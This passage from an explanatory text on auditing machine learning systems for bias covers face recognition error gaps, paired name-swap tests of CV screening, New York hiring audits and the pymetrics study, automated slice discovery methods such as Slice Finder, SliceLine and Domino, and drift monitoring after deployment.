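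That contrast suggests that publicity prompted the improvements, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their rate of improvement is unknown. The three named companies could also have tuned their products to this kind of portrait. They did not have the test set, but the first paper explained how to rebuild it.

IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, counting only answers that its product gave with at least 99% confidence, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. A low error rate can be accurate for the answers it covers, but anyone reporting it must also give the share of each group that the model left unanswered.

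The audit showed where the classifiers failed but not why. Photo quality differed between countries, but it was consistent across the South African portraits, and all of Microsoft's errors in that subset were on darker-skinned women. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) changed only the skin tone of faces in photographs and found that this made very little difference to the answer. The cause is therefore more likely to be other features that tend to accompany skin type, and brightening the photographs would probably not have helped. IBM and Microsoft both attributed their improvements largely to more varied training data. When IBM later tried to assemble such data, it took photographs from the website Flickr without asking the people in them.

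In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon suspended sales to the police.

### Face recognition now

Guessing someone's sex is a different task from face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. Improvement at one may not carry over to the other. In 2019, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on 18.27 million images. When the algorithms compared one photograph with another, false positive rates for Asian and African American faces were often 10 to 100 times those for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

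The harm is greatest when police or shops search a large gallery of photos for one face. A false positive in such a search puts the wrong person on a list for investigation, whereas a phone that fails to recognize its owner only makes them try again. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. It also describes how the pharmacy chain Rite Aid confronted customers, including an 11-year-old girl, because of bad matches. Federal regulators banned the chain from using the technology in its stores for five years.

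NIST now publishes running results for gallery searches. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), last updated in December, covers men and women from four regions, using a gallery of about 350,000 people. In one highlighted example, the false positive rate for East Asian women is about 200 times that for East European women. In another, the rate for West African women is about 19 times as high. A third example shows a rate no more than three times that for East European women. Buyers can avoid much of this disparity by checking these results and choosing a different algorithm.

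The ratios depend partly on who is in the gallery, since having more people who resemble the searched face creates more chances of a false match. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 East European women, about 3.4 times as many. Even if false matches rise in direct proportion to the number of women in each group, a factor of roughly 60 remains unexplained. The gallery held only 10,675 West African women, so their 19-fold ratio probably understates how readily the algorithm confuses one with another. NIST warns against applying the figures to other galleries, and it uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity because it lacks a better measure.

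False negatives (missed matches) and false positives (mistaken matches) tend to have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false negatives depend heavily on the photograph. Poor lighting on dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person can produce a gap between groups. False positives differ between groups even in excellent photographs, possibly because the training data contained too few people from the affected group. A better camera can therefore reduce false negatives without reducing false positives. Britain's National Physical Laboratory has also measured errors by group in the face search that British police use.

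### Changing only the name

Splitting results by group shows a gap but not which part of the input caused it. Women's CVs may differ from men's in many ways besides the name. A *paired test* runs the same case twice with one detail changed, such as a name or a pronoun, so any consistent difference in the output must come from that detail. A chatbot's answers vary from one run to the next, so the tester repeats each version several times. The tester doesn't need to know anyone's real race or which applicants deserved to pass.

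Pairing also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a tester gives a screening model 1,000 CVs, once with a typically white name and once with a typically Black one:

- 480 CVs pass under both names.
- 460 fail under both.
- 45 pass only under the white name.
- 15 pass only under the Black name.

The pass rates are 52.5% and 49.5%. Whether chance could explain this gap depends on the 60 pairs whose result changed. If the name had no effect, they should split about 30–30, and a split of 45–15 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The same three-point gap between two separate sets of 1,000 applicants would be well within chance.

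In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington ran a large test of this kind, summarised in The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV* (2026). They attached names associated with different races and sexes to 554 real CVs and had language models rank the CVs for more than 500 real job listings, which produced over three million comparisons. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in 11%. Black men did worst, losing to other candidates in nearly every test. These results are for 2024 models, so anyone buying a screening tool today would have to repeat the test on the model it uses.

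A model that passes a name test can still discriminate based on schools, places, dates and choice of words, which all carry information about sex, race and age. Amazon's experimental CV-scoring tool, trained on ten years of mostly male applications, marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon neutralised those signals, then abandoned the tool because it could not be confident that no others remained. Swapping names would also have missed the bias found in the experiment with African American English, in which language models convicted speakers of the dialect more often.

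The two methods complement each other because a paired test can show that a particular detail changes the decision, but only results from real applicants show how the whole tool treats the people who use it.

### Hiring audits in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated tools that screen job applicants, and requires employers to tell candidates about the tool. The audits use the *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. The four-fifths rule compares this same ratio with 0.8. An auditor can calculate the ratio without knowing how well anyone would have done the job.

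A vendor often supplies the same tool to many employers, and the city allows the vendor to give an auditor historical data from several of them. The city's worked example appears to merge all the data before calculating the ratio. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) shows why merging the data matters.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for warehouse jobs, and another 100 men and 100 women apply for finance jobs. A tool selects 60 men and 40 women for the warehouse, and 40 men and 60 women for finance. Overall it selects half of each sex, so the impact ratio is 1.0, but within each job the ratio is 0.67.

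### The Stanford study

Bommasani and colleagues, a Stanford-led team, obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screens applicants by having them play online games. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Employers used the recommendations in real hiring and were unlikely to consider an applicant further if the software did not recommend them.

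The tool passes the four-fifths test when results are pooled across all positions, but some of its models fail when each position is tested separately. Bommasani and colleagues counted a failure only if the ratio of selection rates was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| Group | Selection rate, all positions | Pooled impact ratio | Positions that fail | Positions that fail after Benjamini–Hochberg |
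|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

After the correction, almost all the apparent failures for Hispanic applicants disappear, while most of those for Black and Asian applicants remain. The failing positions were also popular, receiving 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants. If the tool had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group in those positions, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

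After correction, 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions failed for Black applicants, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Even an audit by occupation would have missed most of these failures, because the pooled ratio for Black applicants was above 0.8 in both occupations.

The company's own earlier analysis had pooled the positions and found no gap that would prompt scrutiny. The company also tried to remove bias from each model before release, and outside researchers it funded confirmed that the seven models they inspected had a constraint for this purpose. The results with real applicants were evidently different in some jobs.

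The count of failing positions is probably too low. About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and Bommasani and colleagues left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated theirs. Even with 30 applicants, a selection rate of 50% has a 95% interval of plus or minus 18 points, so the test would detect only very large gaps. But applicants who state their race may differ from those who don't, which could shift the results in either direction.

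A failing ratio also does not prove that an employer broke the law. The researchers could not tell how well the games predicted job performance, or whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well. They had data from only one vendor, and game-based tests may behave differently from CV screening.

A clean report on a vendor's whole business gives an employer little protection, though, because hiring is judged one job at a time under US discrimination law. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham (2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*) that the hiring firm bears the legal risk. Vendors may share that risk. In a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, who says that companies using Workday's software passed him over for more than 100 positions, a federal judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under anti-discrimination law.

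Comparing racial groups would not reveal another harm in the same records. Among people who applied to ten positions, the software rejected 4% from all ten, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and repeated rejections were no more common than expected by chance. The people pymetrics repeatedly rejected may share no legally protected trait, but automated searches for slices can look for what they do have in common.

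### When nobody has recorded the group

If applicants have not stated their race, a tester can estimate it from their surname and address. Suppose 40% of Americans with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in a certain district. The odds that someone with that surname in that district is Black are then 40 × 3 to 60 × 1, or two to one, which is a 67% chance. The method assumes that, within each race, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. The tester can then assign each applicant to the most likely group, or count the applicant in this example as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one.

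Mistaken labels usually make a gap look smaller. Take a model with a 4% error rate in group A and 20% in group B. If only 80% of the people labelled B belong there, and 95% of those labelled A do, the measured rates are:

labelled A: 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 4.8%
labelled B: 0.80 × 20% + 0.20 × 4% = 16.8%

The gap has shrunk from 16 points to 12. A tester who knows how accurate the labels are can calculate the true rates if the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors, but often they are related. The method is most likely to label Black people as white when they live in mostly white districts, and a lending model may also treat these people differently from other Black applicants. The measured gap can then be too small or too large.

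When group labels are predicted by a machine, the interval has to reflect the added uncertainty from errors in those labels. *Fairness is in the details* (2025), which audits collections of face photographs, compared its results with and without an allowance for these errors, and some of its verdicts changed, in both directions. Bommasani and colleagues had no names from which to predict people's groups and chose not to guess them.

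Asking people directly avoids these errors, but in Europe it runs into data-protection law, which restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data such as ethnic origin and health. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for bias testing only for providers (roughly, developers) of high-risk systems, a class that includes recruitment tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extends the exception to organisations that deploy high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. In January, European data-protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep such use strictly necessary and clearly limited, according to the National Law Review. The final text requires strict necessity and sets six conditions:

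- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
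- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The extension permits testing but does not require it. Providers of high-risk recruitment tools will have to test, but only from December 2027.

Two of the conditions may hinder the testing that the exception is meant to allow. An outside auditor of the kind New York requires would normally need to see the data, but the ban on access by other parties appears to prevent this. An organisation that deletes its group labels after fixing a model will also have to collect them again to check whether the next update has undone the fix.

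## Searching for groups nobody named

Splitting results by group reveals a failure only if somebody has thought of the group and recorded which cases belong to it. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known chest X-ray model that was substantially worse at recognising a collapsed lung in patients without a chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so these were the patients who still needed the diagnosis. Comparing results by sex or age would probably not have revealed this, and the image labels did not record drains.

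*Slice discovery* is the automatic search for a model's failures in groups nobody has named. A program takes the model and a set of test cases with known answers, and returns sets of cases on which the model seems to do badly for a shared reason.

### Defining the task

Suppose there are *n* test cases, and ℓᵢ is the loss on case *i*. In the simplest version, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The program looks for a subset *S* that meets three conditions:

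- Its average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen margin τ, so that (1/|S|) Σ ℓᵢ over *S*, minus (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ over all cases, is greater than τ.
- It contains at least a chosen minimum number of cases.
- A person can describe it in a few words.

The description makes the slice useful. A hospital that knows its model fails on "X-rays without a drain" can collect more of them or send them to a radiologist, but it can do little with a list of 80 file names.

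Checking every possible slice is rarely practical. In a table with ten columns and five possible values per column, a slice can fix each column at one value or leave it open. That gives six options per column, so there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible slices.

### Searching combinations of columns

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built Slice Finder, which starts with the simplest descriptions and makes them more specific only when necessary:

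1. It lists every slice with a single condition, such as "sex = male".
2. For each one it calculates an effect size, which compares the average loss inside the slice with the average loss outside it.
3. It sets aside the slices with a large enough effect size, tests them for statistical significance, and reports those that pass.
4. It adds one more condition to each of the other slices and repeats the process, skipping any slice that lies wholly inside one it has already reported.

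The effect size is:

√2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

A value of 1 means that the two averages are one standard deviation apart.

Chung and colleagues tested this kind of search on a model that predicts from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The largest group they reported was married people, who made up 14,065 of about 30,000 records and had an effect size of 0.58. That doesn't prove the model has a fixable fault, because married people's incomes may be harder to predict from the available columns. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish groups that are inherently hard to classify from groups that a model classifies poorly because they are rare.

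A variant of Slice Finder grows a decision tree, which repeatedly divides the data in two. However, the slices cannot overlap and can be tiny. Two of the tree's top five slices in the census data contained seven and five people.

### A small example

Suppose a car park uses a camera to read number plates, and the system misreads 100 plates in 1,000 test photographs.

| Misread plates | Dry | Wet | All weather |
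|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 36 of 600 (6%) | 14 of 200 (7%) | 50 of 800 (6.25%) |
| Night | 15 of 150 (10%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| All hours | 51 of 750 (6.8%) | 49 of 250 (19.6%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Slice Finder begins with "day", "night", "dry" and "wet". For a loss of 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the error rate, so it is 0.188 for "night" and 0.059 for "day". The effect size is 1.414 × 0.1875 / √0.246, or 0.53, for "night" and 0.39 for "wet". With a threshold of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in some of their experiments, the program reports "night" and never examines "wet night", because "night" already includes it.

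This is misleading, because the system performs no worse than average on dry nights. The operator might install lamps when the real problem is glare from wet plates. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would make the program skip "night" and find "wet night", which has an effect size of 1.7, but the operator can't know in advance that 0.6 is the better choice.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object to Slice Finder's stopping rule for this reason. Their program gives every slice a score that rewards a high error rate and penalises small size:

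score = α × (slice error rate / overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / slice size − 1)

With α = 0.95, the value used in most of their experiments, "wet night" scores 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 19 = 4.75, ahead of "night" at 1.23 and "wet" at 0.76. The result depends heavily on α. At α = 0.5, every slice in the table scores below zero, so the program reports nothing.

SliceLine is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices without examining every slice. Adding a condition can only remove cases, so "wet night" cannot contain more photographs, or more mistakes, than "night" does. The program can therefore calculate the highest score that any slice inside "night" could reach, and skip all of those slices if that score is too low. It finished in under 45 minutes on 192 million advertising records, using a cluster of computers. *AutoSlicer* (2022) also discards slices below a minimum size, and expands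 the slices with the smallest p-values first.

A minimum group size makes the search fast, but the search then misses smaller groups. SliceLine's default minimum is 1% of the data or 32 cases, whichever is larger. In the 2.46 million census records that Sagadeeva and Boehm used, this excludes any group of fewer than about 24,600 people.

### Clustering a model's internal representations

Photographs and recordings have no columns to combine, but a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers before it produces an answer, and similar inputs tend to get similar numbers. These lists, called representations or embeddings, can be used in place of columns.

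Failing groups should stand out in the network's representations because its answer depends only on them. If X-rays with and without drains had the same distribution of representations, the network would be equally accurate on both. Sohoni and colleagues show that the larger the gap in accuracy, the easier it must be to separate the two groups.

The GEORGE method trains a network in the usual way, takes the outputs of its second-to-last layer, and compresses them into fewer dimensions. It then clusters the cases within each class, so that collapsed lungs are grouped only with other collapsed lungs. Standard clustering methods often missed small clusters, which are frequently the rare groups with the worst performance. Using more clusters finds these groups but also produces spurious clusters, so GEORGE splits the data finely and then filters the results. Across four image tasks, accuracy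 on GEORGE's worst cluster estimated the true worst-group accuracy with less than half the error of overall accuracy. Developers can also use the clusters in retraining.

GEORGE ignores the model's mistakes when it forms clusters. *The Spotlight* (2021) instead searches for regions of the representations where losses are high. *Domino* combines both kinds of information. It uses representations from a separate network that has learned to match images with captions, so that a photograph and a phrase describing it get similar numbers. It then assumes that each case belongs to one of several slices, and adjusts the slices to maximise:

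Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(yᵢ | j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here P(j) is the share of cases in slice *j*. The next term measures how close the image's representation zᵢ is to the centre of the slice, allowing for the slice's spread. The last two measure how common the true answer yᵢ and the model's answer ŷᵢ are in the slice. If γ is zero, the method is ordinary clustering by appearance. A larger γ favours slices whose members share the same kind of mistake, such as healthy lungs that the model labels as collapsed, even if the images look less alike.

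To describe a slice, Domino averages the representations of the images in it and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. The result reflects how the slice differs from other images of that class. Domino then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches this difference.

Domino's developers tested it on 1,235 combinations of data and model whose slices they already knew. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each slice consisted of a rare kind of case, cases that broke a misleading correlation, or cases that were often mislabeled. Domino found 36% of the slices, while earlier methods found at most 23%.

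### Slices made of named concepts

A phrase that fits a slice doesn't necessarily explain why the model failed. Domino gets its phrases from a different network, which may respond to features that the failing model ignores. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by working with *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict a list of named features ("medium size", "lake in the background") and then choose an answer using only those predictions.

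CB-SLICE changes each predicted concept in turn and records how much the final answer changes, which identifies the concepts most likely to cause errors. It then clusters the misclassified cases by their scores on those concepts and describes each cluster using the concepts that most affect which cases belong to it.

In one test the model had to tell land birds from water birds, and most water birds in the training photographs had water behind them. One slice contained land birds that the model had called water birds. The model had also wrongly predicted "medium size" for these birds, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. Background alone did not explain the errors, since the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water.

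CB-SLICE also finds slices where the model gets every important concept right but the final answer wrong. This usually means that the combination of concepts was rare in training, so a developer would collect more examples of it.

The usual measure for comparing these methods is *precision at 10*. For each known slice, testers take the discovered slice that matches it best and count how many of that slice's ten most typical cases really belong to the known one. These are Konforti and colleagues' results for one type of concept bottleneck model:

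| Photographs | Spotlight | GEORGE | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water birds | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Faces | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

CB-SLICE needs a complete and accurate set of concepts, and it cannot find a failure that none of those concepts describes. It also works only on concept bottleneck models, so hospitals could not apply it directly to most products they buy.

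### Proposing descriptions and then testing them

Instead of finding a set of cases and then looking for words to describe it, a program can begin with the words. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, do this for object detection, where a model has to find and label every car, bicycle or face in a picture. Their system works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a short account of the task and lists likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night".
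2. A second model, which handles images as well as text, describes objects in a sample of the pictures. The language model turns patterns in these descriptions into further hypotheses.
3. The image model scores every object from 0 to 1 on how well it fits each hypothesis.
4. The system keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more common as the score rises.

The last step rejected "very distant cars" because the error rate did not rise consistently with the score. It kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks", which would be hard to express in a search through combinations of simple tags.

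For the test, three experts defined 21 kinds of detection failure, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking examples of these and of segmentation failures. GH-ESD's precision at 10 was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best competing method, which tags each object and tries combinations of tags. GH-ESD also gave users far less to read, producing 102 slices to the other method's 3,666, and a larger share of its slices were relevant to a known failure (74% compared with 36%).

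The test probably overstates how well the method works, for two reasons. First, the researchers replaced all errors outside the chosen slices with correct answers, so the system did not have to handle the scattered mistakes that real models make. Second, hypotheses the language model proposed from the task description alone scored 0.62, while those derived from the pictures scored only 0.21. Most of the success therefore came from difficulties that a knowledgeable person might have guessed, and the method may work less well on failures that nobody would expect.

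Scores from different papers are hard to compare. On the bird photographs, *GH-ESD* lists a perfect 1.00 for Domino, which scored between 0.53 and 0.72 in Konforti and colleagues' tests. This may be because Konforti and colleagues drew their validation photographs from the training set, where the failing combinations are rare. The official validation set does not have this imbalance, so a program that uses it has more failing cases to find.

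### Slices of text

It is often unclear what counts as a mistake in a language model's writing. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) therefore compared two models and looked for contexts in which one predicts the next word better than the other. They used about 80 million words from websites, books, scientific papers, computer code and an encyclopedia. For each word, they recorded the probability each model gave it and 768 numbers representing its context.

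Tjuatja and Neubig then trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each of these records from a small number of reusable features. It had 3,000 features and used about 50 per word. They kept the features that marked a clear difference between the two models, used another language model to describe them, and corrected or discarded bad descriptions by hand.

Llama 2 and OLMo 2 predicted the text almost equally well overall but differed on particular kinds of formatting and grammar. Within each family, the larger model was better at archaic spelling and dialect. Training a model to chat made it worse at predicting text overall but better at dialogue. Tjuatja and Neubig judged the features mainly by inspecting them, so nobody knows how many real differences the method missed.

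*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) uses slices to check updates to software agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. A single new failure after an update may be due to chance, and an overall average doesn't show which tasks have become harder for the agent. CASPER forms groups of similar bug-fixing tasks that the old version mostly solved or mostly failed. After an update, developers run a few tasks from each group, and CASPER ranks the groups by how likely the agent is to have got worse at them. This ranking found the affected groups more effectively than a random order.

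Human judgments can replace some of the guesswork. When asked whether London or Montreal is further north, GPT-5 wrongly answered Montreal, perhaps because Montreal is colder. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, suggest that a program could then find a similar question that GPT-5 also got wrong, such as whether Paris is north or south of Ulaanbaatar, and ask a person whether the two errors belong together. Each answer improves the program's estimate of which errors belong to the same group, or slice.

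Researchers tested the approach on online comments that people had already sorted into categories. The program requested labels for the comments whose classification was least certain. For comments that readers had marked "disagree", it reached 85.8% accuracy after 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. Other versions of the program needed 1,000 or more labels and were less accurate. Comments about women or Christians were easier to recognise, probably because comments on each topic share vocabulary. Since the categories already existed, the experiment shows that a program can learn a pattern from few labels once someone has identified it, but not that it can find a new one.

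### Slices that fail by chance

A program that examines thousands of slices and reports the worst will include some that have high error rates only by chance. Suppose a model gets 10% of cases wrong everywhere, and a program examines 1,000 separate slices of 50 cases each. A typical slice contains five errors. The probability of 13 or more is about one in 1,000, so on average about one slice will have an error rate of at least 26%. Another 50 cases of the same kind would contain about five errors.

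The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections require the total number of tests, which isn't known in advance because Slice Finder stops once it has found enough slices. Slice Finder uses *alpha-investing* instead. It starts with a small budget for false alarms, stakes all of it on each test, and gains more with each discovery. This limits the expected number of false discoveries relative to the expected number of all discoveries. Slice Finder tests large slices with few conditions first, on the assumption that these are the most likely to be real.

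Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely in SliceLine because it returns only a few large slices for people to inspect. Whether they are right depends on the amount of data. On the 2.46 million census records, SliceLine examined 39,309 slices with two or three conditions, but it could report only those containing at least 24,583 people. If the true error rate were 10% in every slice, chance would rarely raise the measured rate of even the worst slice of that size by more than one percentage point. In a search of that many slices, the measured rate for a slice of 32 cases, the minimum for small datasets, could easily be 20 points too high by chance.

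Clustering has another problem when a program uses the model's mistakes to form the clusters, as Domino does. Those clusters will have high error rates partly because of how the program chose them, so a significance test on the same cases would overstate the evidence that the model does worse on those groups.

### How people misread slices

Even when a slice is real, someone has to work out what its members have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* tested how well people do this. Fifteen computer science students looked at sets of 20 photographs given to a model that detects objects such as trains, giraffes and broccoli. Domino chose some of the sets, and a similar program, PlaneSpot, chose others. For comparison, the rest were random selections of photographs in which the model had missed the object. The students wrote 180 descriptions of where they thought the model failed.

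For each description, the researchers searched for matching photographs, whether or not the model had got them right. They found enough photographs to check 136 descriptions, and counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching photographs was at least 20 points below its accuracy on that object in general.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
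| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Domino was the only method with a statistically significant advantage over random mistakes. About a quarter of the descriptions based on its slices were still wrong, and a team that trusted a wrong description would have spent money on the wrong problem.

The students could not reliably tell which of their descriptions were right. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for all descriptions based on the two programs' slices. For example, a program might return 20 snowy photographs in which the model missed a stop sign. "Snow" fits all of them, but the model may have recognised hundreds of other snowy signs that the program left out because it was searching for errors. Earlier researchers had often judged slice discovery methods by whether people could find a description that fitted,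 so their results are weak evidence of whether the descriptions were true.

People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each slice, and their descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the slices the programs had chosen and all different for 30%. The students knew machine learning but had no special knowledge of the subject matter, so a radiologist looking at X-rays might do better.

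### Confirming a slice on fresh data

The best answer to both problems is to treat each description as a guess and test it on new cases. A team writes the description down, collects cases that fit it without first checking whether the model gets them right, and measures the error rate. The car park's operator could photograph another 50 cars on wet nights. If the system misreads 70% of plates in those conditions, it will get about 35 wrong, but if the first result was luck, it will get about five wrong. Photographs from dry nights would show whether darkness alone causes the problem.

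This also leaves fewer comparisons to correct for. If a search examines 39,309 slices and the team tests ten of the slice descriptions on the new data, it only needs to correct for those ten tests.

Finding suitable cases can be difficult, however. To test the students' 180 descriptions, researchers used an image-search model to find likely matches, then checked them by hand. They could not find 15 suitable photographs for 44 of the descriptions. Rare cases are often the ones a team most needs to check, but a hospital, for example, may wait years for another 50 patients with an unusual condition.

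A search that finds nothing does not show that a model is safe. *The Spotlight* acknowledges that its method can reveal systematic errors but cannot prove there are none, and Domino's developers warn that such tools could give users "a false sense of security". They recommend continuing to run standard tests on accurately labelled, representative data. No method can find a failure on cases missing from the test set. If the car park had tested its camera only during a dry summer, none of these programs could have found the problem with wet nights.

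## Monitoring after release and the duty to correct

A deployed model will eventually be used on cases that its test set lacked. For example, a car park's plate reader that wasn't tested on wet nights will have to work on them in November, and if the car park keeps records, they will show the misread plates. Monitoring means keeping such records, comparing them with the model's performance at release, and deciding in advance how large a change requires action.

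### Listing the systems first

An organisation can monitor only the systems it knows it has. California requires its state agencies to report every year on their "high-risk" automated systems, which assist or replace human decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six in use. A year earlier the agencies had reported none, as Johnson pointed out in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*.

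Three of the six tools score or sort prisoners and people on parole, two check students' exams and essays for cheating, and one looks for fraud in unemployment claims. One of the prison tools rates people from 1 to 5 on their risk of re-arrest, and the prison department excludes anyone rated 5 from its community re-entry programmes.

The count of six is probably too low. Each agency decides for itself whether a system meets the definition, and six other agencies reported systems and then withdrew them. According to Johnson, the law also does not cover the courts or the University of California.

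### What to record and when to raise an alarm

For each case, a monitoring system should store the input, the model's version and score, the action that followed and, eventually, the outcome. Inputs and scores are available immediately. If a laboratory starts reporting results in different units, a hospital model's scores may jump the same day. Outcomes take longer. A bank that defines default as three missed payments in a year has to wait a year to learn how many of its new customers default.

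Once outcomes arrive, the team can calculate error rates by group, as it did before release, but it needs a rule for telling a real change from chance. Suppose the error rate for women over 60 was 5% at release, and 400 outcomes for this group arrive each month. The standard error of the monthly rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or 1.1 percentage points. A common rule is to raise an alarm at three standard errors above the old rate, here about 8.3%. A team watching 20 such groups would then get a false alarm roughly every two years, compared with about every seven weeks if it set the alarm at two standard errors.

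If the group's true error rate doubles to 10%, the stricter rule has an 86% chance of raising an alarm in the first month. For a group with only 40 outcomes a month, the same rule sets the alarm threshold at 15.3%, and the chance falls to about 10%. The failure would last ten months on average before the alarm went off. Small groups therefore need data pooled across several months or extra labelled cases.

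### A drift statistic and its false alarms

Because banks wait so long for outcomes, they watch for changes in their customers instead. Their usual measure is the *population stability index* (PSI), which compares the share of customers in each category now with the share when the bank built its model:

PSI = Σ (share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

Suppose 80% of applicants were under 60 and 20% were older, and the shares are now 60% and 40%:

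(0.6 − 0.8) × ln(0.6 / 0.8) + (0.4 − 0.2) × ln(0.4 / 0.2) = 0.0575 + 0.1386 = 0.196

As a rule of thumb, a population stability index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. A doubling in the share of older applicants can therefore count as small. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, criticise the rule because it ignores the number of cases and categories. The index also becomes infinite if no cases remain in a category.

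The index produces more false alarms when there are fewer cases. Even when nothing has changed, it averages roughly the number of categories minus one, divided by the number of cases, which is 0.18 for ten categories and 50 cases a day. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with no real drift and an alarm threshold of 0.2. The index triggered an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200.

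The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard significance test, averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size Singh tried. On very large samples, however, significance tests flag changes too small to matter. In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. The test finds the change significant, with a p-value of 0.15%, while the index is only about 0.0001. The index is therefore better suited to large batches and the test to small ones.

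### Why input drift is a poor guide to accuracy

A drift alarm can work correctly and still be a poor guide to errors. In the example with older applicants, suppose the model gets 4% of younger applicants wrong and 20% of older ones. The shift then raises the overall error rate from 7.2% to 10.4%. If the model instead gets 5% of each group wrong, the overall error rate stays at 5%, although the drift index is 0.196 in both cases.

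It can also stay at zero while the model gets worse. During a bout of inflation, a bank's customers may look the same on paper but be less able to repay. Customers can also look riskier when their circumstances have not changed. If a new lender checks everyone's credit file for marketing, every customer gains an extra credit enquiry, and a model that treats enquiries as a warning sign will rate them all as riskier. Watching only the average score is no safer, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out.

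Reacting to every drift alarm can make a model worse. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) examined models that keep learning from a stream of data. In 12 of 29 set-ups, more correct alarms went with higher error, and in two, with lower error. These are correlations, and the result depended on how the researchers defined a correct alarm. Still, a sensible response to a drift alarm is to have experts label some recent cases and to retrain only if errors have increased.

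### Outcomes seen only for the people selected

Labelled outcomes can also mislead. A lender, for example, sees repayments only from people it lent to. Suppose 100 men and 100 women would all repay a loan, and the lender accepts 80 of the men and 40 of the women. The acceptance rates for creditworthy men and women differ by 40 percentage points. But everyone in the lender's repayment records was accepted, so the acceptance rate in those records is 100% for both sexes and the gap is zero. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that this gap is always zero when measured only among accepted people, whatever its true size. For two other common measures, the paper shows that a zero gap among accepted people does not guarantee a zero gap overall.

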